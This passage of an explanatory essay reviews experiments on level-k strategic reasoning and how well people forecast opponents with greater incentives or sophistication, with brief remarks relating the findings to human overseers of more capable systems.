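In this model even the cognitive bound isn't fixed, since a larger prize can raise it, sometimes abruptly. Someone who notices after three steps that every step follows the same pattern can do the rest with almost no extra effort. A slightly larger prize might therefore take that person from two steps to the end of the argument, and a predictor could not have foreseen this from their earlier choices.

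The bound limits what a player can choose, but the actual choice also depends on the opponent. If the player believes that the opponent judges them correctly, the model reduces to a simple rule:

level played = the smaller of (own bound) and (opponent's bound as the player sees it, plus 1)

For example, a player with a bound of 5 plays level 3 against someone she expects to stop at level 2. She plays level 5 against someone she believes can reach level 8, because level 4 is the deepest opponent whose reasoning she can follow and level 5 is the best response to it. Knowing that her opponent is more capable than that doesn't tell her what the opponent will do.

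Alaoui and Penta tested the model with 120 students in Barcelona. They used a version of Wang and colleagues' ten-box game, with payoffs in tokens and a bonus for choosing exactly one less than the opponent. They also paid both players 10 extra tokens for a tie, so that 11 is the best response to 11 and level-10 players don't return to 20. Each number from 19 down to 12 then corresponds to a single level.

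The experiment split half of the students by subject, into humanities students and maths or science students, and the other half into high and low scorers on a logic test. Students knew their own group and their opponent's. Raising the bonus from 20 tokens to 80 (from €1 to €4) moved choices towards lower numbers, and so higher levels, in every group and against every type of opponent. Students in every group also played at higher levels against maths or science students and high scorers than against humanities students and low scorers.

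Some students allowed for what their opponents believed. In one condition, a maths student played against a number that a humanities student had chosen when facing another humanities student. Maths students and high scorers played at lower levels in this condition than against opponents who knew whom they were facing. They seem to have expected the weaker group to think further ahead when it faced a stronger one.

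### Teaching people the answer

The larger bonus applied to both players, so the students may have thought harder themselves, or only expected their opponents to. *Reasoning about Others' Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta 2017, published as Alaoui, Janezic and Penta 2020) introduced a way to separate these two explanations.

Raising only one player's bonus doesn't show whether she is thinking harder, because that player, Ann, might expect her opponent, Bob, to react to it. In the replacement method, Ann plays for the large bonus against a number that Bob chose earlier, in a game where he and his opponent both had the small one. Bob's incentives and beliefs are unchanged, so if Ann now plays at a higher level, she has thought harder. If she goes higher still when Bob also had the large bonus, the extra change comes from her forecast of Bob. Alaoui and Penta report that a large fraction of players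 took their opponents' incentives into account.

A second method tests whether people had reached the limit of their reasoning ability. The researchers gave 80 of the 120 students a tutorial explaining why perfectly rational players would both choose 11. These students then played again, against people who had not had the tutorial. If a student's earlier choice was based only on a guess about the opponent, the tutorial should not have changed it, because the student still faced the same kind of opponent.

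| Student's group | Opponent's group | Change in average number after the tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| Maths or high score | Same | −0.71 |
| Maths or high score | Humanities or low score | no significant change |
| Humanities or low score | Same | −0.85 |
| Humanities or low score | Maths or high score | −1.92 |

Humanities students and low scorers moved almost two levels when they faced the stronger group, so many of them must have been at their limit before. The stronger group did not move significantly when it faced the weaker one, which suggests its earlier choices reflected a low opinion of those opponents.

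The stronger group's choices against weaker opponents barely changed, even though that group heard the same tutorial, which named 11 as the ideal answer. If the tutorial had simply nudged everyone towards low numbers, it would have lowered those choices too.

People's own limits mattered most when they faced someone they believed to be more sophisticated, which is the position of anyone overseeing a more capable system. Experiments that pair people with their peers will mostly measure guesses about those peers, and may be a poor measure of how far the predictor can reason.

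### Doubting that the other player is rational

Expecting other people to stop reasoning early can be a good reason to do the same, according to the Berlin School of Economics' summary of theoretical work by Shuige Liu and Gabriel Ziegler. In *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?*, Friedenberg and Kneeland (2023) looked for people who stop relying on others' rationality before they reach the limit of their ability to think about others' reasoning.

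Their method uses pairs of games. In a simple example, the first player has one option that is best whatever the second player does. The experimenters shuffle the labels on the first player's options between the two games, so that the best one is "a" in one game and "d" in the other. The second player's payoffs stay the same. A second player who thinks the first ignores payoffs should therefore make the same choice in both games. If the second player is certain that the first is rational, the only correct choices are "b" in the first game and "a" in the second.

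A player might also change their choice between the games in some other systematic way. Suppose the second player thinks there is an 80% chance that the first is rational and a 20% chance that the first picks the row containing a lucky number. In the first game, "b" is then worth an average of 13.2 points and "d" 15.2, so the second player should choose "d". This choice takes careful thought about how the first player thinks, but a researcher who counts only reasoning about rational opponents would give the second player a low level.

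The experiment used ring games, in which each player's payoff depends on their own choice and that of the next player in a circle. Friedenberg and Kneeland found that at least 60% of participants could reason further about others than their reliance on others' rationality suggested. These participants also earned more on average than the others, so their doubts about others' rationality may have been well founded. Any limit on their reasoning lay at least one step beyond the level at which they stopped trusting others to be rational.

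In *Testing Cognitive Hierarchy Assumptions* (2017), Fragiadakis, Kovaliukaite and Rojo Arjona asked 81 people to forecast how others had played 11 games, without playing the games themselves. The games resembled the one in Barcelona, except that the bonus went to whoever was three or four below the opponent. For each game, forecasters arranged 20 boxes to show how they thought 20 players had chosen, and earned points for each box that matched a real choice.

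With numbers up to 14 and a distance of three, levels 0 to 4 choose 14, 11, 8, 5 and 2. Of the forecasters, 48% expected some players at every level below the highest one they predicted. If one of them expected to see 5, for example, they also expected 8, 11 and 14. This supports the cognitive hierarchy model, in which players expect a mixture of levels, over the assumption that players expect everyone else to be exactly one level below them. Anyone who expects such a mixture has a reason to play at a low level, however far they can reason.

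### Do levels carry over to other games?

If a level were a fixed ability, someone who reasons far ahead in one game should do so in others. Georganas, Healy and Weber tested this in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication* (2015) by having people play four undercutting games, which resemble the 11-to-20 game, and six of the two-person guessing games introduced by Costa-Gomes and Crawford. People's levels were moderately consistent across the undercutting games but showed no consistency across the guessing games, where even the ranking of players changed from one game to the next.

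Two further results from the same experiment suggest that changing beliefs about opponents aren't the only problem. When the researchers changed the payoffs of a guessing game so that one choice was best whatever the opponent did, behaviour hardly changed and very few people found that choice. Anyone best-responding to any belief about their opponent would have found it. Some people did change their strategy against the player who had scored highest on a set of quizzes, but neither a person's level nor their own quiz score predicted who would.

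Georganas and colleagues conclude that level-k reasoning is one of many rules of thumb people have, and that only some games trigger it. Costa-Gomes and Crawford had found much more level-k reasoning in similar guessing games, but they gave participants longer instructions and made them calculate best responses before starting. This preparation may have taught participants to reason in levels.

Chen and colleagues suspected that unstable beliefs explained much of the inconsistency, so they fixed the beliefs by telling participants that their opponents were fully rational computers. A participant who understands this has no reason to stop reasoning early, so any choice short of the equilibrium should reflect a limit on reasoning. In a second condition, participants played against choices that other people had made. Both conditions included ring games and two-person guessing games. To avoid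 assumptions about level 0, the researchers counted how many rounds of deleting inferior options each choice would survive.

People showed higher levels against the computers than against human choices. About 38% had the same level in both types of game, 6 percentage points more than if levels in the two games were unrelated. Against human choices, the share who kept the same level was no higher than chance.

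An extra 6 percentage points is a small effect, and most people's levels still changed. But their rankings were much more stable. In a randomly chosen pair of participants, the one with the higher level in one game was over three times as likely to have the higher level in the other game as to have the lower. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment without rational computer opponents, in which the correlation between people's levels in ring games and in the beauty contest was only 0.10.

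The computer condition, though, measures only how well people predict a perfectly rational opponent, which they can do in these games by solving the game. An opponent who reasons further than the player, but imperfectly, may be harder to predict.

### Ability and experience

Evidence on whether cognitive ability predicts a person's level is mixed. Georganas and colleagues found that their quiz scores mostly did not predict levels. Chen and colleagues found that people who did better on tests of cognitive reflection (resisting an intuitive but wrong answer) and backward induction reasoned at higher levels, while short-term memory made no detectable difference.

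The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma study by Gill and Rosokha measures the effects of both ability and experience. The 394 students played 25 games, each with a new partner, and after every round the game had a 75% chance of continuing. Before each game they chose one of ten strategies, such as always defecting or copying the partner's last move. In the first and last games they also estimated how common each strategy was among the others, and earned more for accurate estimates.

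The estimates matter because people can choose the same strategy for different reasons, and a researcher can't identify those reasons from the choices alone. Three students might all choose to defect in every round. One thinks all ten strategies are equally common, which fits the level-1 belief that others choose at random. Another is certain everyone else will defect, which fits level 2. The third expects half of the others to defect and half to punish each defection twice, which fits neither level.

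Gill and Rosokha allowed for some error in both beliefs and choices, up to about 11% of the payoff in the first game and 12% in the last.

| Beliefs and strategy fit | First game | 25th game |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 only | 14.7% | 7.6% |
| Level 2 only | 20.1% | 32.7% |
| Both levels | 34.5% | 25.6% |
| Neither level | 30.7% | 34.1% |

Among students who fitted only one of the two levels, those who scored one standard deviation higher on a pattern-completion test of cognitive ability were 9 percentage points more likely to be at level 2. Students were 22 points more likely to be at level 2 in the 25th game than in the first. So 24 games of experience were associated with a bigger difference than two standard deviations of ability.

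However, experience may not have made anyone better at reasoning. Students saw their partners' moves in every game. Someone who has watched many partners defect will expect defection, which fits level 2, even without working out why a level-1 player would choose it. Alaoui and Penta cite a related finding by Gill and Prowse that people with higher IQs learned faster but did not start at higher levels.

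As critics argue, an observed level describes a person poorly. It changes with the opponent, the prize and the game, and about half of Agranov's students showed no meaningful level. But their evidence doesn't rule out a stable underlying ability. When Chen and colleagues fixed people's beliefs about their opponents, the ranking of players largely carried over between two very different games, and several studies link levels to test scores. A predictor can therefore use past play to guess which of two people will reason further. To forecast the level someone will play next, it also needs to know who that person thinks they are facing and how much they stand to gain.

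## Do people notice when they cannot predict an opponent?

Players in level-k models never suspect that an opponent reasons further than they do, but real people can. Many students picked lower numbers when Agranov and colleagues paired them with economics graduate students. But we can't tell from a lower number whether a student had a definite forecast of the graduate students' picks or had given up on forecasting them.

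In *Magic Mirror on the Wall, Who Is the Smartest One of All?*, Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland (2021) designed an experiment to detect people who have given up on predicting their opponent. It compares how much a player, Ann, values two games against another player, Bob. In the first game, Ann only needs to believe that Bob is rational, meaning that he chooses a best response to whatever he expects her to do. In the second, she also needs some idea of what he expects. The second game pays more to anyone who can work out what Bob expects, so a player who values the first game at least as highly probably can't do so.

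### The two games

Ann chooses a row and Bob chooses a column. Each cell gives Ann's payoff and then Bob's, in Canadian dollars. This is the dominance-solvable game:

| Ann's choice | Bob: A | Bob: B | Bob: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0, 6 | 12, 3 | 11, 4 |
| b | 5, 15 | 13, 8 | 0, 13 |
| c | 12, 10 | 8, 9 | 0, 9 |

Column A pays Bob the most whichever row Ann picks. If Ann believes he is rational, she expects him to choose A however far he reasons, so she picks c and expects to earn exactly $12.

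In the large game, Bob's best column depends on Ann's row:

| Ann's choice | Bob: A | Bob: B | Bob: C | Bob: D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0, 12 | 12, 14 | 13, 12 | 11, 8 |
| b | 4, 0 | 14, 0 | 0, 16 | 6, 4 |
| c | 10, 16 | 0, 5 | 11, 0 | 12, 0 |
| d | 13, 7 | 8, 11 | 6, 10 | 0, 12 |

A level-1 Bob expects Ann to choose at random, so he picks C, which has the highest average payoff for him ($9.50). A level-2 Bob expects Ann to pick row a, which has the highest average payoff for her, so he picks B. At higher levels, Bob picks either B or C, never A or D.

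If Ann reasons in levels and trusts Bob to be rational, she can therefore expect more than $12. Row a pays her $12 if Bob plays B and $13 if he plays C. If she is certain he will play B, she can pick row b and get $14. Whatever odds she gives to B and C, her best row pays at least $12.13 on average, so she should prefer the large game.

Suppose Ann is sure that Bob is rational but has no idea how he reasons. Rationality alone doesn't rule out any of his columns. Bob should pick A if he expects Ann to pick c. Ann should pick c if she expects D, Bob should pick D if he expects d, and Ann should pick d if she expects A, which completes a circle. Level-k reasoning never enters this circle because it starts from random play, but a rational Bob could pick either A or D. If Ann thinks he might pick A, a secure $12 looks better than row a, which could pay her nothing.

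Ann might instead worry that Bob isn't rational at all. Halevy and colleagues made row a of the large game safe enough to deal with this. If Ann thinks there is a 30% chance that Bob picks at random, row c of the dominance-solvable game is worth $10.40 on average, but row a of the large game is worth at least $11.10. The large game remains better than rows a and c of the dominance-solvable game for any chance of random play and any attitude to risk. Halevy and colleagues therefore regard their count of people who can't predict Bob as conservative, since someone who doubts both Bob's rationality and their own ability to follow his reasoning may still prefer the large game.

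### Putting a price on each game

In April 2020, 235 University of Toronto undergraduates took part online, all in Ann's role. They chose a row in each game twice, once with an undergraduate as Bob and once with an economics PhD student who had taken advanced courses relevant to the games. Bob had already made his choice in an earlier session, playing against someone from his own group. Participants had to spend at least three minutes on each decision, and they could write notes explaining their reasoning to their "future self".

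Halevy and colleagues then had participants price each game. Participants chose between playing the game with the row they had picked and taking a sum of money, for every sum from $8 to $14 in steps of 25 cents. One randomly selected choice determined their earnings. The prices show which game a participant preferred and whether they trusted Bob to be rational. Someone who picked row c in the dominance-solvable game and priced it at $12 or $12.25 was almost certain that Bob would pick A.

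The main analysis excludes participants whose prices made no sense, such as a price above the most their row could pay. It also excludes those who picked row b in the dominance-solvable game, which is a good choice only for someone who expects Bob to pick an inferior column. This leaves 161 people and 322 comparisons, two per person, with one for each type of opponent.

In 170 of the 322 comparisons (52.8%), participants priced the dominance-solvable game at least as highly as the large one. Level-k, cognitive hierarchy and Nash equilibrium models all predict that nobody would do this.

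Random prices would also split roughly in half, so the total alone is weak evidence. The consistency of people's answers is better evidence. About 70% of participants ranked the games the same way against both types of opponent, compared with the 50% we would expect if their two answers were unrelated.

The notes also suggest that predictability mattered. Some participants trusted Bob to be rational and valued the dominance-solvable game at least as highly as the large one. In 67% of their notes on the dominance-solvable game, they indicated that his choice was predictable, compared with 34% of their notes on the large game. For those who preferred the large game, the figures were 41% and 46%. One participant wrote, "my head is hurting from this back-and-forth thinking ad infinitum".

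Halevy and colleagues stress that the result is stronger among people who trusted Bob to be rational. In 113 of this group's 177 comparisons (64%), participants priced the dominance-solvable game at least as highly as the other game. In the remaining 145 comparisons, they did so 39% of the time. Part of this difference comes from how the group was selected. Halevy and colleagues identified trust by a high price for the dominance-solvable game, which also makes that game more likely to be priced at least as highly as the other. The 64% still contradicts level-k models, which predict zero for this group too, but it doesn't show that trusting an opponent's rationality makes that opponent harder to predict.

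### Undergraduates and PhD students

If more sophisticated opponents are harder to predict, some participants should be able to predict the undergraduates but not the PhD students, and hardly anyone should be able to predict the PhD students but not the undergraduates. The table sorts participants by which opponents they seemed able to predict, meaning those against whom they strictly preferred the large game.

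| Opponents the participant seemed able to predict | 161 people in the main analysis | All 235 people |
|---|---|---|
| Both types | 52 (32.3%) | 67 (28.5%) |
| Neither type | 61 (37.9%) | 90 (38.3%) |
| Undergraduates only | 19 (11.8%) | 29 (12.3%) |
| PhD students only | 29 (18.0%) | 49 (20.9%) |

The reverse pattern was more common. Of the 48 people in the main analysis whose answer depended on the opponent, 29 seemed able to predict only the PhD students. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five, so it doesn't establish that PhD students are easier to predict. Among all 235 participants, the chance of a split as uneven as the one observed is about one in 30, but that group includes people whose prices made no sense. Neither sample supports the idea that more sophisticated opponents are simply harder to predict.

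The largest group could predict neither type of opponent, even though the undergraduates were their peers. This fits the argument that a player with k layers of belief can't represent an opponent with as many layers. Most of the failures in this experiment therefore didn't depend on facing someone more advanced.

Among people who favoured the dominance-solvable game against both types of opponent, its price relative to the large game was about 46 cents lower against PhD students. Halevy and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a PhD student would surely find the best column in the dominance-solvable game and might be harder to predict in the large game. The 2021 paper attributes the lower price to PhD students being less predictable in the large game. That explanation seems backwards, since lower predictability should have made the large game less attractive against them.

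One possible reason is that participants expected people trained in game theory to give the textbook answer. In the large game's Nash equilibrium, Bob picks only B or C. A participant who couldn't derive this might still have thought that a PhD student would avoid strange choices but an undergraduate might not. If so, training can make an opponent easier to predict by leaving fewer plausible choices. The experiment can't confirm this explanation. It also measures the sophistication gap only by education, so we don't know how many levels separated the two groups.

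### Other reasons to prefer the smaller game

The dominance-solvable game has nine cells and the large game has 16, so people may have preferred the first just because it was smaller. Participants therefore also priced two nine-cell control games. Ann's payoffs are the same in all three nine-cell games, but Bob's differ. The table lists his payoffs from A, B and C.

| Ann's choice | Dominance-solvable game | Control without a stable pair | Control with a stable pair |
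|---|---|---|---|
| a | 6, 3, 4 | 6, 10, 8 | 13, 14, 6 |
| b | 15, 8, 13 | 16, 3, 10 | 5, 3, 16 |
| c | 10, 9, 9 | 9, 8, 10 | 10, 9, 9 |

In both controls, Bob's best column depends on Ann's row. In the last game, row c and column A form a Nash equilibrium that pays Ann $12, just as in the dominance-solvable game. But Ann can't infer that Bob will pick A just from knowing that he is rational. This control tests whether people were attracted to a stable pair of choices rather than to a predictable opponent.

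People who favoured the dominance-solvable game over the large one also priced it well above both controls, and priced the two controls about the same. Selection explains some of that difference too, because people who gave the dominance-solvable game a high price were more likely to be in this group. A more direct check drops every comparison in which a participant priced all three small games equally, as someone who cared only about size would. In the remaining 225 comparisons, the dominance-solvable game did at least as well in 110 (49%).

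In the supplement to a revised version of the paper, Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland (2025) also tested for a preference for stable pairs. They dropped everyone who picked row c in both the dominance-solvable game and the control with a stable pair, and who priced that control at least as highly as the large game. Of the 334 comparisons left from the full sample, 171 (51%) still favoured the dominance-solvable game or were ties.

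Ambiguity aversion, the dislike of unknown odds, could produce some of the ties. Suppose Ann expects Bob to choose either B or C but judges each row by the worst odds she considers possible. If the odds she considers possible include certainty of B, row a is worth only $12 to her. If they also include a chance of B below six in seven, row b is worth less than $12. She would then price both games at $12, and Halevy and colleagues would wrongly count her as unable to predict Bob. They worked out how someone this extremely averse would price the control games, and only two choices in the data fit.

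A milder dislike of unknown odds is harder to distinguish from the behaviour the researchers wanted to find. If Ann can't tell how Bob reasons, she doesn't know the odds of his choices, so avoiding the large game is a natural response.

The price list can also create false ties. The large game can be worth as little as $12.13 to someone who reasons in levels, but participants could only give prices in steps of 25 cents. In 24 comparisons, the participant priced both games at $12.25. If all of these participants really preferred the large game, the share of comparisons that favoured the dominance-solvable game or tied falls from 53% (170 comparisons) to 45%.

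### Do the exclusions or later versions change the result?

Leaving out nearly a third of the participants barely changes the result. In the full sample, participants priced the dominance-solvable game at least as highly in 258 of the 470 comparisons (54.9%). The exclusions do remove some very basic mistakes. In 82 of the 470 decisions in the dominance-solvable game, participants picked row b, even though its highest payoff requires Bob to pick a column that is never his best.

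The 2025 supplement reports the same full-sample total, but the revised main analysis keeps 343 comparisons instead of 322. In a robustness check that excludes people who priced all three small games equally from the full sample, the figure fell from 68% in the 2021 appendix to 51% in the revision. The lower figure doesn't support the earlier suggestion that removing people with a taste for small games makes the effect much stronger. Halevy's *Curriculum Vitae* lists the study as a working paper, so its figures may change again.

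### How much doubt does the preference reveal?

Inferring from prices that people failed to predict their opponent depends on assuming that level 0 chooses at random. Suppose Ann instead expects Bob to choose a column with the biggest number in his table. In the large game that number is 16, which appears in columns A and C. If she thinks he is equally likely to pick either, her best choice is row c, worth an average of $10.50. In the dominance-solvable game, Bob's biggest number is in column A, so she expects to earn $12. She would prefer the dominance-solvable game even though she has a definite theory of how Bob chooses in both.

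"Highest" was the third most common word in participants' notes, so this is a plausible way to think. But it can't explain most of the results, because in the main analysis participants picked row c in only 12% of their choices in the large game, and row a in 71%.

Even for those who picked row a, "unable to predict" may be too strong. Suppose Ann gives A a 10% chance and B and C 45% each. She is 90% sure that Bob will pick one of the two columns that level-k reasoning allows, but row a is worth only $11.25 to her, so she prefers the dominance-solvable game. If she thought all four columns were equally likely, she would also pick row a, although it would be worth only $9 to her. Both cases count as failures to predict, even though in the first Ann has a fairly good idea of what Bob will do.

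A preference for the dominance-solvable game also doesn't show that Ann thinks Bob reasons further than she does. She may think he reasons about as far as she does, or in some way that levels don't describe. The abstract of a January 2025 version is more cautious than the 2021 paper. Halevy and colleagues now write that the behaviour "could reveal if the player's belief lies outside the iterative reasoning model".

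Ann may not have reached the limit of her ability either, since she might have followed the level-k argument but chosen not to bet on it.

The prices also measure confidence rather than accuracy. Someone who priced the large game at $13 felt able to predict Bob but could have been wrong. About half of the participants' comparisons showed none of the doubt this experiment can detect. An overseer who is equally confident about a more capable system would have no reason to look for help. To find out whether such confidence is justified, researchers have to ask people for forecasts and compare them with what the opponent does.

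## How well do people predict an opponent with more reason to think hard?

Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves (2020), in *Incentives and Strategic Behaviour*, asked online participants to predict an opponent's choice and compared the predictions with what opponents chose. Some participants knew that their opponent had forty times as much to gain as other opponents did.

The original sample was 834 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk in January 2020. The March 2026 version of the paper adds 880 people from another platform, Prolific, and pools the two samples. Each person played one of two games a single time, after two unpaid practice rounds in which they learned nothing about how others had played.

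### The two games

Both games are dominance-solvable and treat the two players identically, so the table gives only the player's own points.

| Own choice | Two-step game: opponent plays A, B, C, D | Three-step game: opponent plays A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40, 70, 80, 10 | 40, 70, 10, 10 |
| B | 30, 40, 70, 80 | 30, 40, 70, 10 |
| C | 20, 30, 40, 70 | 20, 30, 40, 70 |
| D | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 10, 20, 30, 40 |

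In the two-step game, B always pays more than C, and C always pays more than D. A player who expects the opponent to see this can ignore the cases where the opponent plays C or D, and then A is better than B. In the three-step game, B is worse than C if the opponent plays D, so a player has to rule out D first, then C, then B.

A is the solution of both games. Level-1 players choose the best response to an opponent who picks at random, which is B in the two-step game and C in the three-step game. Level-2 players choose A in the two-step game and B in the three-step game, where only players at level 3 and above choose A.

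Each point gave a participant a one percent chance of winning a prize. Participants who lost received $2 whatever their stakes. Winners received $22 if they had high stakes, which was $20 more than losers got, and $2.50 if they had low stakes, which was 50 cents more.

### Setting each side's stakes separately

Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves used a version of Alaoui and Penta's replacement method to separate the effects of the two players' stakes. In one group, everyone had high stakes and played others in the group. A second group did the same with low stakes. The remaining participants either had high stakes and faced opponents from the low-stakes group, or had low stakes and faced opponents from the high-stakes group. People with high and low stakes therefore predicted the same opponents, so any difference in their accuracy came from their own stakes.

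The instructions explained the matching, so participants knew the stakes for their opponent and for the person their opponent was facing. No participant's choice affected the earnings of the opponent they were trying to predict.

When choosing an action, each participant also estimated the probability of each of the opponent's four actions. The experimenters randomly selected either the choice or the forecast for payment, so participants couldn't use one to hedge against the other.

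### Opponents changed much more than people expected

The table compares how higher stakes changed opponents' play with how much the average forecast changed, both in percentage points. "Dominated" means C or D in the two-step game and D in the three-step game.

| Action | Low-stakes opponents | High-stakes opponents | Actual change | Change in forecast, predictor's stakes low | Change in forecast, predictor's stakes high |
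|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step game: level 2 (solution) | 31.9% | 56.6% | +24.7 | +1.3 | +3.6 |
| Two-step game: level 1 | 39.7% | 28.3% | −11.4 | +1.8 | +1.4 |
| Two-step game: dominated | 28.4% | 15.1% | −13.3 | −3.1 | −5.0 |
| Three-step game: level 3 (solution) | 14.2% | 15.3% | +1.1 | −0.1 | −1.1 |
| Three-step game: level 2 | 32.4% | 48.2% | +15.9 | +1.2 | +3.0 |
| Three-step game: level 1 | 42.7% | 30.2% | −12.5 | −0.8 | +1.8 |
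| Three-step game: dominated | 10.8% | 6.3% | −4.5 | −0.3 | −3.7 |

In the two-step game, high stakes made opponents much more likely to find the solution. The average forecast of how many would find it rose by only about 2 points, which is too little to rule out chance. The prediction error for the solution, meaning the gap between a person's forecast and the share of opponents who chose it, was 16.4 points larger when opponents had high stakes.

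That is less than the 23 points we might expect, given that opponents' choices shifted by 25 points and forecasts moved with them by only 2. The figure is lower because individual forecasts varied widely. For example, someone who expected half of all opponents to choose the solution was wrong by 18 points when opponents had low stakes, but by only 7 when they had high stakes.

People were somewhat better at predicting that opponents would make fewer basic mistakes. In the two-step game, the average forecast for dominated actions dropped by 3.8 points, over a quarter of the actual drop. Participants seem to have understood that someone playing for $22 would avoid obviously bad options, without expecting that person to find the best one much more often.

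Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves conclude that people broadly foresee the direction in which higher stakes change an opponent's behaviour but misjudge the size of the change. For the level-1 action, it is doubtful that people foresee even the direction. Opponents with high stakes chose it less often in both games, yet three of the four average forecasts in the table rose slightly. Those increases are small enough to be noise, but they provide no evidence that people expected opponents to move beyond level 1.

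### The harder game

In the three-step game, raising opponents' stakes hardly changed how often they chose the solution, so it had no significant effect on the error in forecasts of that choice. The higher stakes did move opponents from level 1 to level 2, and forecasters missed most of that change.

This shows up in a broader measure of error. For each of a participant's four actions, Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves calculated the difference between what it would earn if the participant's forecast were right and what it would earn given how opponents really played. They then added up the four differences. When opponents had high stakes, the total was 8.75 points larger in the two-step game and 6.09 points larger in the three-step game, or roughly 2 points per action.

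In the harder game, higher stakes made agents more sophisticated, but they still didn't find the best possible action. An overseer who tracked only whether they found it would have concluded that higher stakes made no difference to predictability.

The finding that level-3 play didn't become more common is less secure than it looks in the pooled data. Between the all-low and all-high groups, level-3 play fell from 19.2% to 14.4% on Mechanical Turk but rose from 9.0% to 16.1% on Prolific. Each group had only about 100 people, but the effect of higher stakes differed between the platforms by more than chance would usually produce. The increase in prediction error was more consistent. For the solution of the two-step game, it was about 16 or 17 points on both platforms, even though the 2026 instructions put less emphasis on the stakes.

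### Does the predictor's own effort make up for it?

Raising the predictor's stakes did improve forecasts, but by less than raising the opponent's stakes worsened them.

| Change in prediction error | Opponent's stakes raised | Predictor's stakes raised |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step game: solution | +16.4 | −1.8 |
| Two-step game: dominated actions | +5.7 | −5.4 |
| Two-step game: expected payoffs | +8.75 | −4.89 |
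| Three-step game: solution | −1.1 (not significant) | −0.7 (not significant) |
| Three-step game: dominated actions | +1.5 | −1.8 |
| Three-step game: expected payoffs | +6.09 | −1.81 |

The two effects roughly canceled for dominated actions. They didn't for expected payoffs, and in the harder game the predictor's effort offset less of the increase in error. Estimates that allow the two effects to interact imply that raising both players' stakes together increased the payoff error by about 4 points in each game and the error about the two-step solution by about 15 points.

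The same estimates suggest that effort helps predictors more when there is more to discover. Raising the predictor's stakes reduced the error about the two-step solution by about 4 points when opponents also had high stakes, but had no clear effect when opponents had low stakes.

The predictors with high stakes seem to have tried harder, since they took 40 to 45% longer to decide. People also took almost 20% longer against opponents with high stakes in the three-step game, but not in the two-step game. Gill and Rosokha cite two other studies in which higher-level players thought for longer. But in the three-step game, slower participants were more likely to choose the level-2 action and no more likely to choose the level-3 action. Nobody assigned people to think for longer, so these comparisons can't establish that extra time improved their reasoning.

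Higher stakes also made people more likely to act on their forecasts. With low stakes, 40 to 50% chose the action that would earn the most if their own forecast were right, compared with 60 to 70% with high stakes. Many poor choices in this experiment therefore came from people failing to use the forecast they had written down.

A better forecast of the opponents with high stakes would often have led to the same choice. In the two-step game, A earned the most on average against both kinds of opponent (55 points against those with low stakes and 50 against those with high stakes). In the three-step game, B was best against both. Anyone who acted on the average forecast would have picked the right action in every condition. Similarly, an overseer can be quite wrong about how often an agent will do something and still choose the right precaution, if the same precaution is best across the whole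 range of possible behaviour.

### Is the problem deeper opponents, or forecasting in general?

People may underestimate how much anyone's behavior changes, however deeply that person reasons. In *Do players correctly estimate what others do?*, Huck and Weizsacker (2002) asked one group to estimate how often a second group had chosen each option in a set of lottery tasks. On average, the estimates favored the more popular option but were too close to an even split. Someone choosing between lotteries has no opponent to reason about, so a difference in reasoning levels can't explain this result.

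The same bias would explain much of the pattern in the two games' forecasts. With four actions, an even split is 25% each, and most average forecasts lay between 25% and the true share. In the three-step game, participants gave the level-3 action a probability of 20 to 23%, but only 14 to 15% of opponents chose it. If participants had simply been unable to imagine opponents who reasoned that far, their forecasts for that action should have been too low.

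The level-1 action is an exception. In the two-step game, 28% of opponents with high stakes chose it, and the average forecasts were 33% and 36%. These forecasts were too high, whereas a pull towards 25% would have made them too low. This fits better with the level-k idea that people expect others to stop reasoning early, although the evidence is one action in one game and a weaker sign of the same pattern in the other.

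The payment rule may also have made forecasts look more cautious than people's real beliefs. Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves used the binarised scoring rule, which converts a forecast into a chance of winning a prize. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the rule by telling students the probability that a randomly selected urn was red and asking them to report it. A student who reports a probability q wins with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the urn is red and 1 − q² if it isn't. When the true probability is 80%, reporting 70% instead of 80% lowers the chance of winning only from 84% to 83%.

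Under this rule, an honest report gives a slightly better overall chance of winning than a cautious one closer to 50%, but the cautious report gives a much better chance if the unlikely colour comes up. When the true probability wasn't 50%, students who saw these chances on screen misreported it 53% of the time, often by moving towards 50%, compared with 20% for students who saw no numbers.

That bias is too weak to explain the under-adjustment by itself. The rule would have to shrink differences by more than 90% to turn a 25-point change in belief into a 2-point change in the forecast. When the chances were shown on screen, almost half of the students' reports were exactly right. Still, four uncertain actions are harder to think about than two urns, so the bias could have been larger here.

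The same person's forecasts also vary from one moment to the next. In *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, Friedman and Ward asked people several times for their beliefs about the same game without giving them feedback, and a large majority changed their answers. So a person's error on any one forecast is partly noise. But if the noise doesn't depend on the opponent's stakes, it can't explain why the average forecast changed so little.

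### How large was the gap?

The experiment measures the sophistication gap in money, but we can roughly convert it to levels by counting each dominated choice as level 0 and every other choice as the lowest level at which a player would make it. By this count, forty times the money raised opponents' average level by less than half a level, from 1.03 to 1.41 in the two-step game and from 1.50 to 1.73 in the three-step game. The true increase in the two-step game could be larger, since people who reason beyond level 2 also choose A.

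The predictors and their opponents came from the same pools of people, and half of the predictors who faced high-stakes opponents had high stakes themselves. The experiment therefore tests how well people predict opponents who have more reason to think, rather than opponents who are able to think further. It has only two settings for the opponent's stakes, so we can't use it to measure how error grows with each added level.

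Some of the extra error would have arisen even if predictors had reasoned equally well about both kinds of opponent. Low-stakes opponents spread their choices fairly evenly, so a vague forecast was close to the truth. High-stakes opponents moved further from an even split, so the payoff error of a predictor who always gives each action 25% rises by 11.2 points in the two-step game and 12.7 in the three-step game when opponents' stakes go from low to high. Participants' errors rose less, by 8.75 and 6.09 points, so they did better than someone who never adjusts, but their accuracy about low-stakes opponents was partly luck.

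Participants also played only once and never saw how their forecasts compared with opponents' choices. A predictor who was 25 points too low on the first attempt might correct much of that error after a few rounds of feedback.

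## Can people learn to predict a deeper opponent by playing against it?

Unlike the people who forecast high-stakes opponents, an overseer can usually compare what it expected a system to do with what the system did. But this feedback may not be enough if a predictor has too few layers of belief to represent the opponent.

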